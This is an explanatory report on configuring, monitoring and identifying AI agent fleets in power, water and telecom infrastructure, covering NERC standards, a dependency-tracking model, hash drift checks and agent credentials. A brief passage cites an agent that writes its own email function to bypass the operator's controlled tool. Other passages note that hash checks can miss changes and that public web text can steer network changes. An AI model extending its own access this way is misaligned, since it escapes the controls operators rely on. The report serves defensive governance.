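# Governing the configuration and deployment of AI agent fleets in critical infrastructure

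## AI agents, fleets and critical infrastructure

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The surrounding software provides the tools, such as a database search, an email account or a command that changes a setting on a machine. For example, a program that reads a pump's sensor data, detects that a bearing is wearing out and books a repair crew is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about pump maintenance is not.

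Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power grids, water supply, railways and telephone networks, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security. The operator runs the infrastructure and answers for the service, and the vendor supplies the model, agent or platform. Private companies make up 80 percent of American owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*, and they range from major firms to one-person local water authorities. Governing agents means controlling how the operator sets up, releases, changes, supervises and stops them. A large power company can hire a team for that work, but a one-person authority will mostly have to trust its vendor.

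### One water utility, three arrangements

A water utility with fifty pumping stations might start with one agent that schedules maintenance. Every night the agent reads the open work orders and the crew roster and writes a plan for the next day. Its mistakes are familiar ones, such as sending a crew to the wrong station. Somebody complains, and a supervisor corrects the plan.

The utility then installs a monitoring agent at each station to watch vibration, motor current and outlet pressure. All fifty copies run the same model with the same instructions and alarm limits, and they do not communicate with each other. Together with the scheduling agent, they form a fleet, which is a set of agents that one organization runs and administers together, whether or not they communicate.

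Later the utility links them. A pump agent that detects a worn bearing reports it to the scheduling agent, which books a crew and queries a pressure-planning agent about how neighboring stations can cover while the pump is out of service. The scheduling agent also sends a parts request to the pump manufacturer's own agent. Agents that pass messages, tasks or results to one another, possibly across organizations, form an agent network. A fleet is defined by who administers its agents, so the manufacturer's agent is in the utility's network but not in its fleet. The utility receives that agent's messages but cannot inspect or change its instructions.

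### Configuration, and why equipment is different

An agent's configuration is everything adjustable that shapes its behavior. For a pump agent, this includes the model version, the written instructions, the tools it can call, its permissions, the memory it keeps from earlier shifts, and limits such as the vibration level that triggers an alarm. Deployment puts a configuration into service at particular sites and connects it to live data and sometimes live equipment.

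Small differences in configuration can matter more than the choice of model. The pump agent can only give advice if it has permission to write only to the work-order system, but it can stop the pump if it has permission to write to the pump's controller.

Office information technology (IT) includes email, billing and document storage. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. The two once had little in common. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes how OT moved from mechanical to digital controls over the past forty years, and from isolated to internet-style networks over the past thirty.

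An agent's error in office IT usually leaves something a person can correct, such as a wrong invoice. In operational technology (OT), the error moves equipment. A pump that runs against a closed valve can wreck itself, and restoring the earlier setting does not repair it. Delay can also do harm. A power grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives millisecond load balancing as a task for which people are physically too slow. The paper distinguishes errors of commission, where a system acts wrongly, from errors of omission, where it fails to act when it should. Holding every doubtful action until somebody has reviewed it is the obvious safeguard in an office, but in a control room it can cause errors of omission while preventing errors of commission.

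### Where agents are at work in 2026

Reports of "autonomous" infrastructure cover very different arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen set out four modes of oversight: the system acts with no routine human involvement; a supervisor can interrupt it; a person must approve each high-impact action; or people set the goals and limits and the system works within them. They describe the difference between supervision and approval as crucial. Under supervision, the system acts unless someone stops it, whereas under approval it waits until someone agrees. Most of the named deployments in the power sector remain on the approval side, with staff acting on what the software prepares.

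The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses several agents to review outages, periods when a power plant or line is out of service. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, in that role it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analyst time per outage day. One agent writes a nightly report that flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. The agents share context through a common orchestrator, a component that coordinates them, so they form an agent network as well as a fleet.

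The system processes the next day's roughly 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start their shift. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro, a senior vice president at the vendor, OATI, gives no figure for how often reviewers overrule the agents or how much of the 40 hours remains. OATI also hosts the models and agents in its own data centers, as Latitude Media reported, so CAISO depends on OATI for both software and hardware.

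State Grid's company in Hangzhou, China, has a comparable arrangement with an agent called Guangqing. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, describe it at work on August 6, the city's 24th hot day in a row. When a warning appeared that a 220-kilovolt substation risked overload, the shift leader typed the problem into a computer, and Guangqing produced a load map, an analysis and a plan for supplying the area by another route. Dispatchers then issued the orders themselves, at least half an hour sooner than with manual forecasting. The agent supports more than 20 kinds of work across 505 substations and 9,517 lines. It takes one kind of action on its own, which is to text local staff about the probable cause after a brief voltage dip, and this moves no equipment.

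The role of AI is less clear in other cases. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that the Yalong River company launched an AI platform in July for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading at a 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan. "Dispatch" could mean that the software proposes a schedule or that it issues one. The gains a company official described were in planning, where analyzing river inflow and preparing an operating plan now takes about ten minutes instead of one to two hours.

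Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, gives an AI system direct control over part of its operations. The system, called the Optimizer, deploys control energy, the reserve power that corrects sudden mismatches between supply and demand. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, by Swissgrid communication manager Steiner, describes how the Optimizer began as a decision aid that control-room staff hardly used, partly because using it took so long. Swissgrid then turned it into an autopilot, which was in operation by May 2025. It now determines how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff watch the grid and regularly check the results. Steiner calls it an AI tool, not an agent, and its job is far narrower than a typical language-model agent's, but it acts on the power system without prior approval. Steiner does not report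 an error rate.

Telecommunications has the clearest case of language-model agents changing live equipment settings. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, in service in Germany since November 2025, manages the radio access network, the antennas and base stations to which phones connect. Geelen, writing for the company, describes a chain of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size. A second assesses whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and recommends measures. Another carries them out, for instance by reallocating capacity or adjusting the network's configuration. Text that outsiders write on public websites can therefore lead to a change in network settings. The first agent verifies the information, but that check is also automatic.

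Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month, according to Geelen in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. Deutsche Telekom also reports that during the Carnival season in February 2026, the system checked 611 mobile sites around some 130 large events and adjusted only the five that reached peak load. The company gives no count of actions that failed or that staff reversed. It is extending the system to the Czech Republic and Croatia.

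Deutsche Telekom is ahead of much of its industry here. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes telecom agents as analyzing network data, finding faults and recommending actions, with unattended decisions as a longer-term ambition. An executive at the French operator Orange described the same path in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), with agents first assisting staff, then recommending actions, then acting within set boundaries, and eventually coordinating work across different parts of the network.

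There is little public evidence about AI agents in water and transport. OpenMined mentions autonomous railroad operations and AI management of oil and gas pipelines but names no operator. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* refers in general terms to AI that coordinates traffic flows and predicts disruptions. Sharma and Pursiainen describe crawling robots and underwater vehicles that are used more to inspect water systems than to run them. Water and transport operators may still have agents controlling equipment, but claims about those sectors rest on less evidence than claims about power and telecoms.

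### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper that also proposes policy remedies, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. Lee, who runs the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos and so has a commercial interest in such warnings, sees AI moving from supporting roles into the control loop, the repeating cycle in which a system measures a physical process and adjusts it. Lee also says boards and investors are pushing for speed, which leaves less time for testing. The wording on agents is milder, with some companies said to be "exploring" them in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

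The named deployments show agents in limited roles. Swissgrid's Optimizer handles one kind of reserve power, and RAN Guardian handles one part of a mobile network. People still make the decisions in the California and Hangzhou deployments. The evidence does not show that agents already run power stations unattended.

Safeguards can also lag behind AI systems that only give advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgment, but if it is even roughly right, the gap already exists in tools that forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, before any of them has permission to operate equipment. People also rely more on advice under pressure. During a heat wave, a dispatcher who receives a plan half an hour before a manual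 one would be ready may not use that time to check it.

Regulators have recognized that they lack even a list of how utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns include misconfiguration errors. Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The known uses in the state are modest. Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on vegetation. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventories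 will mix simple forecasting models with agents.

The number of agents seems likely to grow first, whether or not their authority grows with it. Hangzhou's power company plans a cluster of Guangqing agents. Deutsche Telekom is preparing MINDR, a multi-agent system that would diagnose and repair faults across its whole network, with first production releases planned for 2026. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes a route for grid control rooms proposed by researchers at South China University of Technology and their partners. Specialized agents would first take on the most demanding tasks. Agents would then cooperate across several control desks, and finally a hierarchy of agents would carry out dispatch from end to end. People would supervise throughout, and the agents' outputs would have to stay within a set of safe actions.

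Going from one agent to many changes four things, as the water utility shows. Many agents share the same setting, so one wrong vibration limit makes fifty stations miss the same fault. Agents also affect one another, so a false report of a worn bearing can lead other agents to send out a crew, raise the pressure elsewhere and order parts before anyone has looked at the pump. The fleet becomes hard to keep track of, and after two years of trials, replacements and vendor add-ons the utility may not know which agents are running or what each has permission to do. Finally, reviewers become scarce. If fifty agents each ask for approval ten times a shift, two people in a control room have to handle 500 requests.

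## Recording and controlling what each agent is configured to do

An operator that doesn't record how it set up its agents cannot tell when one of them changes. Software engineers have long handled this problem with configuration management, the practice of recording what a system consists of and controlling how it changes. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) takes four steps from the established standards: identify the items, control changes to them, keep records of their status, and verify and audit the result. Those standards deal mainly with source code, libraries and release packages, which stay the same until somebody edits them, but several parts of an AI agent can change without anyone at the operator changing them.

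### The four steps, applied to an agent

Identification means deciding which parts of an agent get their own name and version number. If a water utility keeps separate entries for a pump agent's instructions, its vibration limit and each of its tools, it can see from its records that somebody raised the limit at station 12, rather than only that the agent changed. The utility's fifty pump agents share most items, so it can record the model and the instructions once and list only what differs at each station, such as the pump's rated pressure.

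Under change control, an authorized person must check what else a change affects and approve it before anyone makes it. Staff are used to this for program code but may be less careful with an agent's instructions, which look like ordinary text. "Book a crew when vibration is high" and "book a crew when vibration stays high for an hour" can look like the same rule, but under the second, a failing bearing runs for an hour before the agent books a crew. Approval must also come before release, and release needs its own safeguards.

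Status records show which version of each item is approved, where it is running and which changes are pending. They have to include past states as well as the current one. After a pump fails, investigators need to know what the agent's limit was at the time of the failure, which may differ from the current setting.

Verification compares the running agents with their approved and recorded configuration, called the baseline. Drift is any departure from the baseline, in configuration or in behavior. An audit also tests whether the record is complete, because checking each recorded agent would not reveal a running agent that is missing from the record, such as one left over from a trial.

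### What the baseline has to hold

A conventional baseline is mostly a list of installed software. An agent needs a longer list because text, data and outside services also shape what it does. Quessadda-Vial counts agents, instructions, tools, models, workflows and policies as separate items. For a utility, the list could look like this.

| Item | What to record | Can it change without the operator acting? |
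|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor, exact version, settings such as randomness | Yes, if the vendor hosts it |
| Instructions | Full text, including text that the platform adds | Yes, if the vendor controls part of the text |
| Tools | Version, address, accepted inputs, and the description that the model reads | Yes, if another organization runs the tool |
| Permissions | What each tool and account can read and write | Rarely, though a change in a shared account system can widen them |
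| Memory | Starting contents, and rules for what the agent may store | Yes, during normal work |
| Reference material | Manuals, procedures and the index used to search them | Yes, if other people maintain them |
| Limits | Alarm levels, and caps on spending or number of actions | Only if the agent or the vendor has permission to write to them |
| Connections | Other agents it exchanges messages with, and points where a person must approve | Yes, if another organization changes its own agent |
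| Supporting software | Agent framework and libraries, with versions | Yes, if updates install automatically |

The hosted model is probably the most important case. An operator that reaches a model over the internet usually selects it by name, and the vendor can change which model that name refers to. Some names are also too vague to serve as a baseline. For example, Deutsche Telekom describes its RAN Guardian agents as built on Gemini 2.5, but that name covers several models of different sizes. A contract can require the vendor to keep one exact version available and to announce when it will retire that version, which gives the operator time to test a replacement.

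A less obvious problem is that a change to a remote tool can alter an agent's behavior without changing any file at the utility. A language model chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each one. If the pump manufacturer rewrites the description of its parts-ordering tool, the utility's scheduling agent may start ordering parts in situations where it used to wait. The tool can also return different data even if its description stays the same.

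An agent's memory changes as it works, so freezing the memory would defeat its purpose. The baseline can still fix the starting contents and the rules for what the agent may store. Regular copies let the operator see what the agent had stored by a given date and restore an earlier copy if it stored something false.

Operators, even large utilities, will depend on vendors for much of this information, because only the vendor knows what runs in its own data center. In conventional software, vendors can supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a product. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, operators can use these lists to find which of their systems contain it. Quessadda-Vial argues that SBOMs and related formats mainly describe software packages, build processes and datasets, and do not capture how an agent's instructions, tools, models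 and policies fit together. A bill of materials for agents would have to add those items and name the outside services that the agent calls. The vendor would also have to supply an updated list with every new version, since the one from the day of purchase would not cover a model replaced later.

### What the North American grid standard requires

The electricity sector already has binding rules on configuration. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States they become enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The configuration standard, CIP-010, applies to computer systems that NERC's criteria class as having a high or medium impact on the grid.

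The version in force in December 2026 is CIP-010-4. It requires a baseline with five kinds of entry:

- the operating system or firmware
- commercial and open-source software that the utility installed on purpose
- custom software
- network ports that accept connections
- security patches

A utility must authorize and document any change that departs from this baseline, and update the baseline within 30 calendar days of completing the change. For high-impact systems, it must also check for departures at least once every 35 calendar days and investigate any unauthorized ones.

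A utility that ran an agent on a covered computer would have to list the agent's framework and libraries, and probably a model file installed on the same machine. It could perhaps count the agent's written instructions as custom software, but CIP-010-4 does not mention them. The list also has no obvious place for tool descriptions, memory, alarm levels or a model that runs in a vendor's data center. A utility could therefore comply fully and still have no record of most of what determines its agent's behavior.

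The deadlines suit equipment that changes a few times a year. An agent that saves notes after every eight-hour shift would update its memory 105 times between two checks 35 days apart. If somebody raised an alarm level the day after a check, the wrong level could stay in place for almost five weeks. But both deadlines are maximums, and there is little reason to wait that long to check an agent's written settings, because software can compare them with the baseline every time the agent starts.

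NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which has been approved and will soon replace the current version of CIP-010, drops the five-part list and the 30-day update. Utilities will instead have to authorize changes that alter the behavior of security controls, and each utility will define which changes those are. NERC's examples include software updates and changes to network access, passwords, event logs and protection against malicious code. After such a change, the utility will have to verify that the altered controls still work. The 35-day check for unauthorized changes remains for high-impact systems.

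The change was prompted by virtualization, the use of software versions of physical computers. Operators can create and delete these virtual machines quickly, and a machine may not stay on one server. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), NERC wanted to allow approaches "beyond a baseline-only configuration" for this reason. One of them is to monitor the parent image, the template from which the virtual machines start. A similar approach would work for a fleet of agents. The utility with fifty pump agents could closely control one shared definition and then confirm that every copy started from it.

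CIP-010-5 is concerned with the behavior of security controls, so it may miss important changes to agents, although a rule about behavior might sound better suited to them than a list of software. If an engineer raises the temperature at which an agent reports an overheating transformer, firewalls, passwords and logs all work as before, so the rule does not clearly require anyone to approve the change, even though the utility could lose a transformer as a result. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence also include records that authorize a system to make changes automatically. A utility might therefore give a single approval to an agent that reconfigures protected systems, instead of approving each change. This would save a great deal of work, but the approval's value would depend on the limits placed on the agent.

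CIP-010-5 also requires the 35-day monitoring only "per system capability." A utility that can show a system is incapable of a required action can choose an equally effective alternative on its own. NERC's example is a "black box" device whose firmware offers few settings. FERC was concerned that utilities would use this exception without anyone noticing, so it ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, make utilities report when they use the exception, and submit yearly figures. A hosted model is a different kind of black box because the utility cannot inspect it. It is unclear whether the exception would cover hosted models, but NERC's criteria could help settle the question.

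FERC's order took effect on May 26, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees utilities. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) lets utilities switch earlier, on one of three dates that work out to January 1, 2027, July 1, 2027, and January 1, 2028. A utility stays under CIP-010-4 until it switches, so for now the older list applies to everyone.

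### Agentic Configuration Management

CIP-010 lets utilities control individual changes, but neither version requires a map of how the items depend on one another. In a fleet, those dependencies determine how far a change reaches. Quessadda-Vial, of the consultancy PwC, compared five platforms for managing AI applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five keep versions of instructions, but none has a built-in model of dependencies or a baseline that nobody can alter afterwards. To fill this gap, Quessadda-Vial proposes Agentic Configuration Management (ACM), a common way to describe agents' configuration, whichever software framework they run on. ACM does not run the agents itself.

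ACM divides an agent system into items and records each item as a series of immutable revisions. Changing even one word of an instruction creates a new revision with its own identifier, and the old one stays on file. A release baseline is a fixed set of specific revisions, such as revision 14 of the instructions with revision 3 of the work-order tool. Because these revisions cannot change, the operator can reconstruct the baseline years later.

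Each revision moves from draft through validated, approved, released and deprecated to archived, and it can never move back. ACM keeps this life cycle separate from runtime events, which record what an agent did. Every event refers to the revision that was running at the time, but no event can alter a revision. An investigator can therefore replay the events of an incident against the configuration as it stood then.

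Each link between items has a type, such as "uses" (an agent uses a tool) or "contains" (a workflow contains an agent). The type determines what happens when the item at one end changes. A blocking link passes the effect on and may put the dependent item out of use until someone reassesses it. A warning link passes on a notice that the item needs attention. An informational link records the dependency but passes nothing on, and a fourth setting switches propagation off.

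#### A shared tool and three agents

The water utility from the previous section has a pump-monitoring agent, a scheduling agent and a pressure-planning agent. The scheduling and planning agents use the same tool to look up the condition of each pump, while the monitoring agent reads its sensors directly. The scheduling agent is also part of a workflow that produces the nightly maintenance plan. Now the tool's supplier releases a revision that reports outlet pressure in kilopascals instead of bar, so every pressure value is a hundred times larger.

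ACM gives each item one of three impact statuses, in ascending order: None, Local (someone changed this item directly) and Propagated (a change elsewhere reaches this item). The tool starts as Local and everything else as None. ACM then applies one rule to every item, over and over:

*new status = the highest of the item's starting status and the statuses passed on by the items it depends on*

Under ACM, each organization defines the transfer function that determines what a link passes on. ACM requires only that the function always give the same output for the same input, never give a lower output for a higher input, and always give None for None. The last condition prevents a link from creating an impact where there was none. This example assumes that all the links are blocking and that an input of either Local or Propagated gives Propagated.

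| Item | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-condition tool | Local | Local | Local | Local |
| Scheduling agent | None | Propagated | Propagated | Propagated |
| Pressure-planning agent | None | Propagated | Propagated | Propagated |
| Nightly maintenance plan | None | None | Propagated | Propagated |
| Pump-monitoring agent | None | None | None | None |

In the first pass, the change reaches the two agents that use the tool. The maintenance plan depends on the scheduling agent, which still had the status None when that pass began, so the change reaches the plan only in the second pass. The third pass changes nothing, so the process stops at a fixed point, a set of statuses that the rule leaves unchanged. The utility now knows it must recheck the two agents and the plan before it trusts them with the new tool, and it can leave the monitoring agent alone.

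The process always stops because a status can only rise and there are only three levels. Each item can rise at most twice, so five items allow at most ten rises. For the same reason, the work grows only in proportion to the number of links and should remain manageable for large fleets.

ACM looks for the least fixed point above the starting statuses, which marks only the items that the change can account for. This matters when items depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the pump-monitoring agent and a new leak-detection agent each use the other's output. If both had the status Propagated, the rule would leave them that way because each mark would justify the other, even though neither would trace back to the tool. The least fixed point leaves both at None and saves the utility two unnecessary reviews.

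A mark of Propagated means that an item's earlier approvals may no longer hold, not that the item has failed. ACM then combines the impact status with the item's life-cycle stage, test results and supporting evidence to classify the item as eligible, restricted or blocked. The organization also defines this classification rule, which has a weakness: it considers the impact status but not the type of link that the impact came through. In the example, a warning link with the same transfer function would have given the same result as a blocking link. An operator that wants warnings to count for less has to build the difference into the transfer function, but three statuses allow few distinctions.

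#### How well does it work?

Quessadda-Vial tested ACM on LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three widely used agent frameworks. A separate adapter translated each framework's configuration into ACM's format, and the same program then processed all three. The program gave the expected result on every framework in 27 scenarios, including invalid life-cycle changes, missing dependencies and drift, although three of the scenarios passed with documented departures from the original plan.

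A second set of tests measured how far changes spread through a system of 11 items and 13 links. Small and intermediate changes affected two items, and replacing the model affected five. ACM reduced the number of configuration elements to inspect by 84.6 percent for the small change, 69.2 percent for the intermediate one and 61.5 percent for the model replacement. These figures do not measure working hours. The results were identical across five repetitions and all three frameworks, as expected from a deterministic calculation.

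A separate comparison on 13 items and 18 links gave the most useful result. When the shared model changed, checking only the items directly linked to it found six of the nine affected items, while ACM found all nine. The other three were workflows that depended on the model through an intermediate item, much as the maintenance plan depends on the pump-condition tool. A careful person following every link would also have found them, but that becomes harder to do reliably as the number of links grows.

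These tests show that the program does what its design specifies, but not that it would prevent failures at a utility. Quessadda-Vial designed the model, the scenarios and the expected results, and acknowledges that all three could share the same mistaken assumptions. The test systems were also tiny, whereas fifty pump agents would have 450 items if each had its own copy of the nine kinds in the earlier table. ACM does not yet cover long-term memory, continual learning or the common protocols through which agents connect to remote tools and each other. These include some of the parts most likely to change without any action by the operator.

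Keeping the map complete may be harder than calculating with it. CrewAI determines some links only when the agents run, so the adapter had to supply them separately. If someone forgets a link, the calculation still finishes and gives a wrong answer that looks normal. The calculation also starts only after someone records a change. If the tool's supplier had switched to kilopascals without announcing it, no item would have received the status Local, and ACM would have reported that nothing was affected.

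A dependency map is also less useful when every agent uses the changed item. If 50 pump agents run on the same model, an operator hardly needs a map to know that a new model affects all of them. The map helps more with items that only some agents use, such as a tool shared by 12 of the 50.

### Detecting drift with hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. ACM stores a digest with every revision. An operator can use the same technique to check whether a running agent still matches its approved definition, the written-down part of its configuration:

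1. When someone approves the agent, software puts the definition into a standard form, with the settings in a fixed order, so that differences in layout do not affect the hash.
2. The software calculates the hash and stores it in a register together with the approval.
3. Each time the agent starts, and at regular intervals afterwards, the software collects the definition that the agent is actually using and calculates the hash again.
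4. If the two hashes differ, the definition has changed since approval. Separate hashes for each item show where.

The third step matters because hashing the approved file again would prove only that nobody had altered that file. The agent could still be running a different configuration.

The operator can also enforce the check by refusing to start any agent whose hash is not in the register. Each time the definition changes, the new version must then be approved and given its own entry. This would catch an engineer's quick fix as well as an intruder's change. It could also keep a badly needed agent out of service until someone approves the fix, so the operator needs an emergency procedure. Anyone who can write to both the agent and the register can make the hashes match, so no single account should control both.

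Hashes make it easy to find an agent whose settings differ from the rest of the fleet. If 49 pump agents have the same hash for their shared settings and one has a different hash, an operator can spot the odd one without reading any configuration files. But matching hashes show only that the settings are the same, not that they are correct. If somebody approved the wrong vibration limit for all fifty agents, every hash check will still pass.

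#### Why the same hash can hide different behavior

An agent's definition often contains only the model's name or a remote tool's address, so its hash stays the same when the vendor replaces the model or the tool's owner changes what the tool returns. The definition usually also omits the agent's memory and the documents it searches, partly because including them would constantly change the hash.

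An agent may also extend its own abilities. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that can run code writing itself a function for sending email, which bypasses the email tool that the organization controls. The hash would still match because the approved definition would not have changed. The paper treats this as an emerging risk, since most agents in companies today cannot run code without restrictions.

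An agent may not do the same thing twice, even if nothing has changed. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent can take different steps each time it carries out the same task, and that a task can take anything from a handful of steps to thousands. They conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behavior in advance, because there is no single behavior to verify, and so argue for judging each action as it happens, which is the job of a policy engine. For configuration management, this means that an approved definition allows a range of behavior, and operators cannot tell from the hash what an agent will do within that range on a particular night.

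An operator can narrow the gap by including more in the check. It can log the exact model version with every response, if the vendor reports one, and hash each tool's description whenever the agent connects to the tool. It can also run a fixed set of test cases every day, such as sensor readings from a pump known to have failed, to see whether the agent still raises the alarm. Of the three measures, only the daily tests could reveal that the vendor had replaced the model without changing its version number.

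Such tests need many repetitions. Suppose an agent used to recognize the failing pump 99 percent of the time and now does so 95 percent of the time, missing five times as many failures. It would still pass ten tests in a row about 60 percent of the time. Over 100 tests it would fail about five times, compared with about once before, and the operator would have a reasonable chance of noticing. Repeating dozens of test cases 100 times each takes thousands of runs, which may be practical every week but perhaps not every day.

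The grid standards are also moving toward monitoring behavior. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) points out that "baseline" means something different in CIP-015-1, a new standard for monitoring traffic inside a utility's networks, than in CIP-010-4. In network monitoring, the baseline is a description of normal traffic, not a list of installed software. ReliabilityFirst lists CIP-015-1's effective date as October 1, 2028. Such a baseline could expose the agent that wrote its own email function, because the agent would open a connection that is unusual for the network, but it would not expose a scheduling agent that uses its usual connections to send crews to the wrong stations.

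## Identifying agents and deciding who may change them

Suppose a water utility finds that its work-order system has sent three repair crews to a pumping station where nothing is broken. Its records of approved configurations will be of little help until it knows which agent booked the crews, who asked it to, and who last changed that agent. Computer systems handle such questions through identities. A system first authenticates whoever connects to it, by checking that they are who they claim to be, and then authorizes them, by deciding what they may do. Both steps are routine for employees but harder for agents, because an agent can act for several people, start other agents and exist in many copies.

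### One agent from registration to retirement

The utility should first enter its scheduling agent, which books crews and orders parts, in its registry of approved agents. The entry should name a person rather than a department as the agent's owner, so that someone specific is responsible for responding when the agent malfunctions at night. If the owner changes jobs, the utility should appoint a new one before closing the previous owner's account.

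The agent also needs an identity that is hard to fake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. One common method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the agent's machine, and the public key goes into the registry. When the agent connects to the work-order system, three things happen:

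1. The work-order system sends a random number.
2. Software on the agent's machine signs the number with the private key.
3. The work-order system checks the signature against the public key in the registry.

An eavesdropper gains nothing by recording this exchange, because the next connection uses a different number. The exchange doesn't need to involve the language model. If the model never receives the key, no text can trick it into revealing the key.

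The registry ties the identity to a role. The scheduling agent might have permission to read work orders and the crew roster, book crews for the next day, and order parts worth up to $2,000. It would have no access to pump controllers, because it doesn't need it. Security engineers call this least privilege, and it is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because nobody can list in advance every step an agent will need to take. A cautious operator can start with a narrow role and widen it when the log of refused requests shows that the agent needs more access.

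To use its role, the agent receives a token, a signed string that specifies what the holder may do, in which system and until when. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a train ticket. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get a prototype running. Those keys then end up in configuration files and logs. If a thief copies a one-year key at a random moment, it will work for another six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. Operators can also bind a token to the agent's private key, so that a thief would have to steal both.

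Short-lived tokens make agents dependent on the service that issues them, and an outage of that service matters more in infrastructure than in an office. Fifty pump agents with 15-minute tokens need 4,800 renewals a day. If the issuing service fails, the whole fleet loses access within 15 minutes, and the utility could lose its vibration alarms at every station. The utility would probably do better to give the pump agents longer-lived tokens for reading sensors and reserve the short-lived ones for actions such as ordering parts.

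The same dependence arises when systems check an agent's permissions centrally on every request, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. Checking only at startup is riskier. In one of their scenarios, a company does this, and an attacker then takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent continues to call sensitive account functions under the permissions granted at startup.

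To retire an agent, the utility has to switch it off, stop issuing it tokens, cancel those still valid, destroy its private key and close its accounts in every other system, including the pump manufacturer's ordering site. The registry entry should stay, marked as retired, and no later agent should reuse the name, so that investigators can still interpret old log entries.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

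A registry goes out of date unless somebody regularly compares it with the agents that are running. Some agents will be running without an entry, and some entries will have no running agent. In the second case, somebody has often stopped the agent but left its accounts active, so an attacker could use them. An entry can also match a running agent but name an owner who has left the organization.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from the registry. This stops an unregistered agent that has its own key, but not one on an engineer's laptop that logs in with the engineer's account, because the work-order system cannot distinguish it from the engineer. NIST describes this arrangement as common and warns that it makes a central registry difficult to maintain. To find such agents, a utility has to check other sources,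 such as network traffic to model vendors, the vendors' bills and the software installed on staff computers.

It is hard to say how many unregistered agents a typical operator has. Surveys of managers are weak evidence because managers cannot count agents they do not know about. The inventories that New York now requires from its utilities have a similar weakness, since a utility that compiled its inventory from its registry would leave out any unregistered agents.

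An operator can better estimate the size of its own fleet with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of network traffic finds 40 agents and a search of vendor bills finds 30, with 24 agents on both lists. The bills then include 24 of the 40 agents found in the traffic, or 60 percent. If they include 60 percent of all agents, the fleet has 50. The two lists together contain 46, so both searches missed about four. The estimate assumes that the searches miss agents independently. An agent that runs a free model on a laptop would appear on neither list, so the true number is probably higher.

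### Why shared credentials break accountability

When an engineer gives an agent their own password, every log records the agent's actions as the engineer's. If the agent deletes a maintenance history overnight, the engineer cannot easily show that they were asleep and had asked for something else. An engineer who deleted the history on purpose could also blame the agent. Security specialists call what is missing here non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions, in comments to NIST, asked for logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent carried out.

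If fifty pump agents shared one key, the log would show that a pump agent had reported a healthy bearing, but not which agent. If someone stole the key from station 12, the utility could cancel it only by cutting off the other 49 stations as well. It might hesitate to do that on a hot day, and the thief would keep access in the meantime.

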